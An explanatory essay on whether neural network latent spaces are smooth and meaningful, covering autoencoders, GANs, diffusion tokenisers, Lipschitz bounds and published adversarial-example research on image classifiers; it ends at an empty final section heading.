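# Are the latent spaces of neural networks smooth and meaningful? What adversarial examples show

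## What it means for a latent space to be smooth and meaningful

A latent space is the space of internal codes that a neural network computes for its inputs. Researchers often assume that similar things lie close together in this space and that a short move through it changes the content only a little. Some measures of image similarity and many generative models rely on this assumption. The best-known reason to doubt it is the existence of adversarial examples, which are images with very small, calculated changes that alter the network's answer but would not alter a human viewer's.

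### Inputs, layers and representations

A computer stores a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel, so a picture H pixels high and W pixels wide is a list of 3·H·W numbers. This list is a vector, which we can think of as a point in a space with 3·H·W dimensions. A language model also turns text into numbers, by looking up a learned vector for each word or fragment of a word.

The network passes this vector through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The layer's outputs, called activations, differ from one input to the next. The full list of a layer's activations for an input x is the input's representation at that layer, written R(x). The layer's latent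 space is the space in which these lists are points.

Schaerf (2025) points out in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* that the term also has a stricter meaning, which comes from the autoencoder. In this kind of network, an encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder expands that list into a copy of the input. In Schaerf's illustration, the narrowest layer, called the bottleneck, holds three numbers, so every image becomes a point in three-dimensional space. Only the bottleneck is a latent space in the strict sense, although any layer has one in the broad sense. A decoder can turn any point into an image, including points that no real image produced. An ordinary classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) has no decoder, so getting from its representation back to an image requires searching for an image that produces that representation.

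*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) defines R(x) for classifiers as the activations of the next-to-last layer. It measures the distance between two inputs in latent space as ‖R(x₁) − R(x₂)‖₂, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their activations. The same formula gives a distance between two lists of pixels, but pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look to a person. Shifting a photograph of a picket fence sideways by the width of one slat changes a great many pixels, but people would still see the same picture.

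### Where the assumption comes from

Almost every point in pixel space is an image that looks like television static. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, and the manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that they lie near a thin, curved region, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) quotes Cayton's 2005 remark that the dimensionality of many data sets is "only artificially high", because a few underlying parameters describe each data point. For example, when a camera moves around a room, each frame contains many thousands of numbers, but the camera's position accounts for most of the variation between frames. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image, which is why the region must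 be curved.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, list the hypothesis among the general assumptions that help a machine learn. The first assumption on their list is smoothness, which means that if x ≈ y, then generally f(x) ≈ f(y), where f is the function to learn. They consider smoothness useful but insufficient for raw inputs such as pixels, because the function may rise and fall exponentially many times over those inputs. They propose using the data to learn a representation in which simple measures of similarity work.

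A latent space is commonly defined as one where similar items lie close together. According to Schaerf, this definition assumes that every point decodes into a sensible image, the points around it decode into slight variations, distances match perceived similarity, and a point between two images decodes into a mixture of them. Researchers also make this assumption well beyond images. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) sets two requirements for a latent space of decision trees: "local smoothness" (similar codes give similar trees) and "global coherence" (some directions in the space capture meaningful properties).

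None of this follows from the manifold hypothesis, which describes the data and not what any particular network learns from them. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the low-dimensional representation is not formally guaranteed to have the desired mathematical properties. For language models, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that representations lie near a smooth manifold but not exactly on it, and warns that smoothness may fail where the model's behaviour changes abruptly.

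### Four claims in one phrase

"Smooth and meaningful" covers at least four claims, and evidence against one need not touch the others.

Input stability is the claim that a small change to the input makes only a small change to the representation or output. A pair of nearly identical inputs with distant representations or different answers would refute it.

Shared meaning is the converse property, that inputs with close representations look or read alike to people. A counterexample is a pair of inputs that look nothing alike but have the same representation (a collision) or almost the same one (a near-collision). *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) describes the two failures as opposites, with too much sensitivity to small changes in one and too little sensitivity to large changes in the other.

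Path coherence requires every point on the straight line between two representations z₁ and z₂, given by (1 − α)z₁ + αz₂ as α goes from 0 to 1, to correspond to a sensible intermediate input. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) applies this standard to text, where points between the codes of two real texts should still decode into fluent text. Gibberish halfway along would refute the claim that the space is coherent. Images can be harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues suggest that different categories occupy separate manifolds with nearly empty space between them. If so, there may be no natural picture halfway between a cat and a car, and someone has to decide whether a hybrid is a good mixture or a failure.

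Stable invertibility means that one can recover the input from its representation, and that a small error in the representation causes only a small error in the recovered input. The first condition requires the network to be injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. A single collision violates this condition, even between two photographs that nobody can tell apart, because the exact pixel values must be recoverable. An injective network can still fail the second condition, because its inverse may magnify tiny errors without limit. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) calls this an exploding inverse.

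A single counterexample disproves the strict form of any of these claims, but weaker versions about typical inputs or random changes may still hold, so it matters how the claims are tested. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* checks local smoothness by adding random noise to codes and correlating distances before and after decoding, which measures average behaviour. An adversarial search looks for the worst case, so the two tests can give different results and both be correct.

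### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A function is continuous if you can keep the change in its output as small as you like by making the change in its input small enough. Multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero are all continuous, and so is any chain of continuous steps. A classifier built from these steps computes a continuous score for each category and picks the highest, so its label switches where the top two scores tie. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", described what networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". This is misleading if taken literally, because only the final label jumps.

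The real dispute, then, is partly about how fast the output changes. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, which Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, defines as

K = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ / ‖u − v‖₂, over all pairs u ≠ v.

K is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two points. ("Sup" means the smallest number that no pair exceeds.) Szegedy and colleagues show how to bound K later in the same paper. A layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights W and sets negative results to zero stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which multiplying by W can lengthen any vector. The bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, so eight layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 5 give a bound of 5⁸, or 390,625. A function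 that stretched distances that much could be continuous and still change its output greatly after a tiny change in input. A small enough bound proves that no tiny change can flip the answer, but a large bound doesn't prove that one can, since the layers need not all stretch along the same direction.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use an operation called self-attention to combine information across the words of a text. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard form of this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can grow without limit. It does have one if the inputs are confined to a ball of fixed radius. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this as a minor restriction because inputs are bounded in practice.

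A Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 50 makes the constant 50 times larger, although each input keeps the same neighbours. It is more informative to compare how far an invisible change to the input moves the representation with how far a visible change does. No value of the constant can show that a latent space is meaningful. A network that returns zero for every input is as smooth as possible, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it gives a cat and a car the same representation.

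### A linear map that fails twice

Let an input consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, of which people can see only x₁, and let the representation be a single number:

R(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 50·x₂

The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 0.02) look identical, since x₁ is 0 in both, but their representations are 0 and 1. These are as far apart as the representations of (0, 0) and (1, 0), which look different, so input stability fails. Shared meaning fails too, because (1, 0) and (0, 0.02) look different but both have the representation 1. Both properties fail even though the function is mathematically well behaved, since it is linear and has a Lipschitz constant of about 50.01.

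Small variations on the formula separate the claims from each other.

| Representation of (x₁, x₂) | Input stability | Shared meaning | Stable invertibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 50·x₂ | fails | fails | fails: many inputs give 1 |
| the pair (x₁, 50·x₂) | fails | holds | holds |
| 0 for every input | holds | fails | fails |
| the pair (x₁, x₂/1000) | holds | holds | fails: an error of 0.001 can become an error of 1 |

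Path coherence depends on how a representation is turned back into an input. Suppose a decoder turns each value z of the original one-number representation into the input (z, 0). As z moves from 0 to 1, the visible number rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the path is coherent. Testing the map only along such paths would reveal no problem.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that many inputs with small weights can have the same effect as a large weight like the 50 above. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m. If each input shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output changes by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 numbers. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the output changes by about 5.9, though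 no number in the image changes by more than one step.

### Finding and training against such inputs

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, computes how the error would respond to a slight change in each weight, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Gradient descent on an input keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input's numbers towards any computable goal, such as a wrong answer or a match with another input's representation. In the linear example, the smallest change that takes R from 0 to 1 moves x₂ by about 0.02 and x₁ by only 0.0004. The search finds this change, which people cannot see, even though its goal does not require the change to be invisible.

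An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, using such an optimisation, so that a network's output changes but a person's answer would not. If a classifier outputs "yes" whenever R exceeds 0.5, then (0, 0.02) is an adversarial example made from (0, 0).

At each step, adversarial training searches for the change to the input, within a fixed small limit, that raises the network's error most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered input under its original label. If the correct answer in the linear example depended only on x₁, this procedure would push the weight of 50 towards zero. A network trained this way is called robust, and one trained only on ordinary data is called standard.

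## Generative models, whose latent spaces are trained to be smooth

The strongest argument that latent spaces are smooth and meaningful comes from generative models, which make new images or text by decoding points in a latent space. They are trained to decode whole regions of the space into sensible output, whereas classifiers are trained only to predict correct labels.

### Noise and penalty in the variational autoencoder

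An ordinary autoencoder learns only to copy its inputs, so it may scatter its codes and leave gaps that decode into nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling proposed in 2013, adds noise and a penalty. For every coordinate of the code, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model then draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and gives the decoder

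z = μ + σ·ε.

Each image therefore occupies a small cloud of codes. The decoder is trained to rebuild the image from any point in the cloud, so it tends to produce similar output throughout. Where the clouds of two images overlap, a code could have come from either image, and the best output is a compromise between the two. The compromise adds little error if the images look alike, so training tends to put similar images next to each other.

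The encoder could defeat the noise by shrinking every cloud to a point or by moving the clouds far apart. The penalty discourages both. It measures how much each cloud differs from a standard Gaussian centred on the origin, called the prior, and for each coordinate it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The KL penalty is zero for a cloud with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Moving the mean to 10 raises the penalty to 50, and shrinking σ to 0.01 instead raises it to about 4.1. The penalty therefore keeps the clouds near the origin, with fewer gaps between them.

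Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) write in *Adversarial examples for generative models* that the decoder of a well-trained VAE should produce similar outputs from similar codes. This property concerns only the decoder. Training adds noise to the code and never to the image, so the training objective doesn't explicitly require the encoder to give nearly identical images nearly identical codes.

### Interpolation and arithmetic in generative adversarial networks

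A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns codes drawn at random from the prior into images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. Training therefore penalizes the generator for bad images in any region that the prior samples often. The generator is also continuous, so images along a path through such a region should change gradually and mostly look plausible.

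Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, checked for smoothness in the latent space of a GAN they had trained on just over 3 million photographs of bedrooms. They picked nine random codes, each a list of 100 numbers, and decoded points between each code and the next. Every picture looked plausibly like a bedroom. In one series a room without a window slowly acquired a giant one, and in another a television seemed to turn into a window. Sharp jumps would have suggested that the generator had memorised its training images.

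Earlier work on word vectors had found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". Radford and colleagues tried similar sums with the codes of generated faces. The results were unstable when they used one face for each concept, but became consistent when they averaged the codes of three, presumably because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each face.

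White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, measured how meaningful such directions are. He subtracted the average code of unsmiling faces from that of smiling faces to get a "smile vector", then scored new faces by how far their codes lay along it. With a VAE, this score identified smiles with 87% accuracy, against 92% for the best purpose-built classifiers in his comparison. With a GAN that had an added encoder, accuracy was only 68%, while guessing "not smiling" every time would have given about 52%.

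A direction can also encode attributes other than the one it is named for. When White used a smile vector to remove smiles from photographs, the faces also became more masculine. About 53% of the women in the training data were smiling but only about 40% of the men, so the smile vector was partly a gender vector. Balancing the data before computing the averages removed the effect.

### Perceptual path length

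A few attractive interpolations are weak evidence, since other paths may look worse. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, wanted a way to compare generators by number. They had in mind paths along which an object appears halfway although it is absent from both ends. Their measure, perceptual path length, is

l = E[ d(G(z(t)), G(z(t + ε))) / ε² ],

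where G is the generator, z(t) is a point on the path between two random codes, ε is 0.0001 and E stands for the average over 100,000 samples. For each sample, one decodes a random point on the path and another a tiny step further on, then computes the perceptual distance d between the two pictures. The division is by ε² because d grows with the square of a small change.

The distance d comes from the activations of an image classifier, weighted to match people's judgements of similarity. Perceptual path length thus uses one latent space to measure another, and the score misses any change that the classifier misses. A low score means the picture changes slowly on average. It doesn't rule out rare, sudden changes, and, like a low Lipschitz constant, it doesn't show that the space is meaningful.

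StyleGAN, proposed by Karras and colleagues, has two latent spaces of 512 dimensions each. A small mapping network turns a random code z into an intermediate code w, which controls the generated image. Karras and colleagues argued that the first space has to be warped. If the training faces include no long-haired men, for example, the generator must warp the space so that no likely code produces one. The intermediate space doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo some of the warping. On faces, the perceptual path length, which is lower for smoother spaces, was 412.0 for a conventional generator and 200.5 for StyleGAN's intermediate space.

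They then gave the conventional generator a mapping network too. Its score was 324.5 in the intermediate space but 896.2 in the original one. The generator and the faces it can produce are the same in both cases, so smoothness depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

A latent space that is smooth on average can still have regions that are not. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, scored pictures of cats by how fast the picture changed around each latent code. Low-scoring pictures tended to show well-formed cats, and high-scoring ones malformed cats. They hypothesise that because the discriminator penalises broken images, the easiest way for the generator to improve is to stretch the regions that yield good ones. This would squeeze the broken images into small regions where the output changes rapidly.

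To counter this, they added a training term that favours equal changes in the image for equal steps in the latent space. On faces, the term cut the path length from 158.0 to 122.5 and barely affected the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones, where lower is better. On cars, the path length fell from 981.6 to 651.2, but the FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43. The smoother generator was also much easier to invert, meaning a search could more reliably find the code behind a given picture.

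### Why a straight line can leave the space

Path coherence, as defined above, concerns the straight line between two codes. When the codes are drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian, that line passes through a region that contains hardly any of the codes used in training.

In a space of 512 dimensions, each coordinate of a random code has an average square of 1, so the squared length of the code is about 512 and its length is about 22.6. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7. The midpoint of two independent codes has a variance of only ½ in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 256 and its length is about 16, more than nine standard deviations below the typical length. The prior almost never produces a code this short, so the decoder has had almost no training on codes like it.

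White pointed out the problem with an example in 100 dimensions, where the length falls from about 10 to 7. His remedy was spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a chord:

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ]·z₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ]·z₂,

where θ is the angle between the two codes. Random codes in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so at the halfway point both weights are about 0.71. The squared length is then about ½·512 + ½·512 = 512, as it should be. In White's pictures from one GAN, the images in the middle of the straight paths were weak, and the arcs between the same endpoints had no such dip.

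*Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) plots the squared lengths of a VAE's codes for photographs of animal faces and finds that these also concentrate around the number of dimensions, 1,024. However, *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) notes that spherical interpolation performs poorly between codes that are recovered from natural photographs rather than drawn from the prior. Even a code of the right length can fall in one of the "dead zones" White warned of, regions that the prior covers but that training never filled with images.

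A latent space may still have coherent curved paths even when a straight line through it fails. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) trains an image generator to move along arcs on a sphere instead of straight lines.

### Distances in a curved space

Another reason to distrust straight lines is that a decoder stretches some parts of the latent space more than others. Suppose a code is a single number. As the code goes from 0 to 1, the decoded image moves through pixel space at a rate of 2 per unit, and from 1 to 1.1 it moves at a rate of 100 per unit. Codes 0 and 1 are ten times further apart than codes 1 and 1.1, but the path between their images has a length of only 2, while the path between the images for 1 and 1.1 has a length of 10.

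Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, illustrate this with a VAE's codes for handwritten zeros and ones. Two codes on opposite sides of the boundary between the digits look very close, while another code of the same digit as one of them looks far away. They argue that this is a misreading of the map. For a small step Δ from a code z, the change in the decoded image f(z) satisfies

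‖f(z + Δ) − f(z)‖² ≈ Δᵀ(JᵀJ)Δ,

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each coordinate of the code. Adding up these small changes gives the length of any path, and the distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path. This makes the latent space a curved (Riemannian) space, in which the shortest path is usually not a straight line.

A VAE's decoder can also estimate uncertainty for each pixel. When measuring distance in the latent space, Arvanitidis and colleagues included the rate at which this uncertainty changes, which makes paths into regions without data longer. Ordinary networks estimate uncertainty badly in those regions, so the team used a component designed to give high uncertainty far from the latent codes of the training data.

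They tested the new distance by sorting codes into groups without labels, using 1,000 images of each digit. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the groups matched the true digits with an F-measure of 77.57% using straight-line distance and 94.28% using the curved distance. For 5, 6 and 9, the score rose from 64.93% to 81.13%. Images also changed more smoothly along the shortest paths under the curved distance than along straight lines, where they changed abruptly at the boundary between zeros and ones.

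The results show that a latent space can hold useful structure that straight-line distance misses. However, they are partly due to the added component, which is designed to make paths across gaps in the data longer. The distance is also based on pixel differences, which match perception poorly for large changes but are more defensible for tiny steps. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs for faces and street numbers, with straight lines close to the shortest paths. Straight-line distance is therefore more misleading for some models and data sets than for others.

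### Diffusion models and image tokenisers

Many current image generators are latent diffusion models. An autoencoder, often called a tokeniser, first compresses images into codes. A diffusion model then learns to make new codes by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The autoencoder's decoder turns each new code into a picture. The new codes contain small errors and fall between those of the training images, so the decoder has to handle codes that no real image produced.

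Researchers no longer assume that an autoencoder's latent space will suit a generative model. *EQ-VAE* (2025) fine-tunes existing autoencoders for a few epochs (passes through the training data) so that transforming an image transforms its code in a matching way. This makes the latent space less complex and easier for a generative model to learn. *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (2026) adds a training term for local continuity. It shows gradual transitions from one animal species to another, although selected pictures are weaker evidence than a measurement over many pairs of images.

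Such measurements exist for text. *Cosmos* (2025) compresses passages of 128 tokens (words or word fragments) into a code of 16 vectors and notes that broad regions of the space have no text assigned to them. It tests these regions by decoding mixtures of two codes, with and without added noise, and measuring the perplexity of the resulting text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

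*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* applies the same kind of test to 100 random pairs of texts, decoding 101 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair in latent space. The highest perplexity on the line was roughly a third as high when the encoder and the diffusion model trained together as when the diffusion model's training signal did not reach the encoder. Paths can therefore be more or less coherent, and a change in training can improve their coherence considerably.

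*Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) presents InterpTok, a tokeniser trained on points between codes as well as on the codes themselves. In a version with extra training penalties but no training between codes, a code's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class of image twice as often as in an earlier tokeniser, MAETok. However, that version's codes occupied three times as many effective dimensions (the directions that carry most of the variation) as MAETok's. InterpTok matched its rate of same-class neighbours with a third fewer effective dimensions. InterpTok's generator also achieved a better FID with 32 or 64 denoising steps than with 250, whereas every other generator in the comparison got worse with fewer steps. The paper attributes this to the combination of the latent space and a decoder that produces sharp images between codes.

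Smoothness is only part of what makes a latent space useful for generation. *Diffusing in the Right Space* (2026) compares a wide range of tokenisers and trains several diffusion models on each. The quality of the generated images correlates strongly with how well the codes separate by meaning and how well they preserve spatial structure. The paper also cautions that earlier studies often tested the properties they favoured, including one form of smoothness, on only a few tokenisers.

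### Attacks on the encoder

These tests all start from codes and examine the decoder's output. Kos and colleagues started from images instead. They imagined a sender who uses a VAE to compress a picture of a kitten and a receiver who decodes it. An attacker tries to alter the picture slightly so that the receiver sees something else, such as a request for money.

Their most effective attack takes a source image x and a target image with code z_t, and searches for an altered image x* that minimises

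λ·‖x − x*‖ + ‖E(x*) − z_t‖,

where E is the encoder and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. They ran it on VAEs and on VAE-GANs, which add a discriminator to the VAE's training, and reported mainly the VAE-GAN results because its pictures were better. On handwritten digits, with one particular 0 as the target, the altered versions of every other digit decoded into zeros 100% of the time, according to a classifier that checked the reconstructions. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect. The encoder therefore tolerates typical disturbances but fails under a calculated one.

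The attack has limits. It never succeeded when the target was one particular 8. When the target was the average code of all eights, it succeeded 12% to 100% of the time, depending on the original digit. The changes to the digits were also visible, with a root mean square of about a tenth of the range from black to white per pixel. On photographs of street numbers, 11 of 12 altered images decoded into zeros, but two of the 12 already looked like zeros to a person, and two more could be read either way. On faces, most reconstructions closely resembled the target.

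The encoder is the half of the model that fails. The search looks for an image whose code lies near z_t and never runs the decoder. Given such a code, the decoder draws something close to the target image, as a smooth decoder should. The encoder violates input stability, because a modest change to the image moves its code a long way. It also violates shared meaning, because the altered image and the target look different but have nearly the same code. A smooth decoder cannot repair either failure, and its smoothness helps the attacker, because the code only has to match z_t approximately.

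Autoencoders may still be harder to attack than classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that Tabacof and colleagues found them much harder. Kos and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained a classifier on the VAE-GAN's codes and attacked that classifier instead. When the target was a 4, the classifier labelled every altered digit as a 4, but none of the reconstructions passed as a 4. A code can therefore lie on the "4" side of a classifier's boundary without decoding into a 4.

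A latent diffusion model can generate good images even if its encoder is fragile, because after training it makes new images by producing a code and decoding it, without using the encoder. The quality of generated images is therefore weak evidence about whether the encoder gives similar images similar codes. A smooth generator also does not protect a classifier of its images from adversarial examples. One theorem derives the existence of such examples from the assumption that the generator is smooth.

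## Small input changes that flip a classifier's answer

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that invisible changes to a photograph could make each network they tested mislabel it, even if the network had labelled the original correctly. Researchers had tended to assume that a network able to recognise unseen photographs would also recognise these altered copies, even though a classifier's training rewards correct labels and has no term that keeps the representations of nearly identical images together.

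### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues took an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. They looked for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1,

where f is the classifier. The limits on the pixel values form a "box" that keeps the result a valid picture. Gradient methods cannot solve this problem directly, because a label jumps from one category to another and gives no slope to follow. They therefore minimised

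c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

inside the same box. The loss measures continuously how far the network is from answering l, and c sets how strongly the search favours small changes. They used L-BFGS, a relative of gradient descent that also estimates curvature, and adjusted c to find a small change that still produced the label l. The method only approximates the minimum, so even smaller changes may exist.

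On AlexNet, an eight-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. Distortion is the root mean square change per pixel, so this is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Szegedy and colleagues published a random selection of the altered photographs. The photographs look unchanged, but AlexNet labels them as ostriches.

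The search also worked on a network of about a billion weights that had learned from YouTube images without labels. Small changes to photographs of cars made a simple car detector, trained on the network's last layer, miss the cars. The problem therefore also occurs in representations that a network learns without classifying.

A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misread only 1.64% of ordinary test images of handwritten digits, each 784 pixels. An average distortion of 0.058 was enough to bring its accuracy on the training digits down to 0%. A linear classifier with no hidden layers needed about the same, 0.062. A heavy penalty on large weights raised the distortion needed for the linear classifier to 0.14, but it then misread 20% of ordinary test digits. Random noise did far less harm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times larger than the distortions of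 around 0.06, made the digits hard for a person to read but still left accuracy at 51%.

Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into halves and trained networks on each. Changes made to fool a network trained on one half caused one of the same design, trained on the other half, to misread 5.9% of digits, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The smallest change that fools one network therefore mostly fails on others, but a larger change in the same direction often fools networks trained on none of the same digits.

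### Random directions look meaningful too

Another finding in the same paper seems to support the view that latent spaces are meaningful. Researchers often interpret a unit by collecting the images that activate it most. One unit in a digit network, for example, responded most to digits with a diagonal stroke. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions in a layer, ranking images by φ(x)·v, where φ(x) is the representation and v is a random vector. The top images for a random direction shared visible properties, as they did for single units, both in digit networks and in AlexNet, which was given photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in its individual units.

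This evidence comes from looking at rows of unaltered images from a held-out set. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that the method does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs. The result may also arise because the images that score highest along any one direction have partly similar representations. If natural images with similar representations usually look alike, almost any direction will appear meaningful. A layer can represent natural images this way and still place an altered photograph far from the original.

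### Rare pockets or a steep slope

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that lie close to nearly every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. This would explain why random noise does little harm and why such inputs don't appear in test sets. It doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since there is no obvious reason for networks trained on different data to have pockets in the same places. They also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch distances. The bounds for its eight weighted layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, excluding the normalisation steps, is about 790,000, which is large enough to permit adversarial examples.

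Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that these flips result from the classifier's nearly linear behavior rather than a jagged map. As in the earlier calculation, many small changes add up when each follows the sign of its weight. For a linear score s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by up to ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a digit classifier has 784 weights with an average size of 0.05, and ε is 0.25. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score can shift it by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8. A score of 5, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 99.3%, can fall to −4.8, or 0.8%. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel. When the weights are all about the same size, the typical shift is only 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, which is 28 times smaller. This ratio grows with the square root of the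 number of pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi et al., 2015) derives a similar gap between random and adversarial changes for linear and quadratic classifiers.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25, up or down, whichever made a wrong answer more likely, raised the error rate to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

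They then treated deep networks as if they were linear near each image. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training error J once and sets

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ),

so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the error. With ε = 0.25, a deep digit network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For a network trained on small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

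Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of one digit by varying amounts (ε) in a fixed direction. The classifier's scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, so adversarial examples filled a broad region. If they lay in tiny pockets instead, a single slope measured at the original image should be a poor guide to finding them. The breadth of the region helps to explain why the same example can fool different networks, since networks that learn the same task may learn similar weights. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a strongly nonlinear network, whose units respond only near learned points, both misread one, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

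### Tests of linearity

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network whose only nonlinear step is to replace negative numbers with zero (a ReLU network) is made of many linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a way to find every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one piece to another. If the strict linear account were right, an image and its fast-gradient-sign version would lie on the same piece.

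In the networks tested, which classified digits and small photographs, the line from an original image to its adversarial example crossed many linear pieces, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction. Gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. In robustly trained networks, the line crossed up to five times fewer pieces, so these networks were more linear than standard ones but less vulnerable.

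These results rule out the strict version of the linear explanation for the networks tested. A weaker version still holds, because small changes can add up to a large shift in the score even if the slope varies. Linearity alone cannot be the cause, since a linear function with small enough weights is stable. Whether a small change flips the answer depends on how steeply the score changes in its worst direction, compared with how far the score is from the point where the answer changes.

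### Networks with random weights

Designers usually give each weight a smaller starting value when a unit has more inputs, but larger images can still make a network more fragile, as a linear score with random weights shows. Suppose an input x has d values with an average square of 1, so that its length is √d, and the weights w of a linear score s(x) are drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. The score is then typically about 1 in size, and w has a length of about 1. The shortest change to x that reverses the score's sign has a length of |s(x)|/‖w‖, or about 1. This is 1/√d of the input's length, or about 0.26% for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

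Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that the same scaling holds for random ReLU networks with several layers, provided the depth is fixed and the layer widths don't differ too extremely. For any given nonzero input, a step along the gradient almost certainly reverses the sign of the output. The step's length relative to the input's is at most a constant divided by √d, where the constant grows with depth.

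The proof first shows that the gradient at x is not too small and the output not too large. It then follows a ball of inputs around x through the layers and shows that the gradient barely changes within the ball. The network is almost linear there, so the calculation for a linear score applies. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) had already proved the result for two-layer networks.

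Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random network becomes almost constant if its depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because its output hardly changes from one input to another.

These networks are untrained, so small input changes can flip a network's answer even without training. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks fail for the same reason. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extends the result to trained two-layer networks whose weights stayed close to their random starting values. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that ordinary trained networks can be much less linear than this proof requires.

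### A limit set by smooth generators

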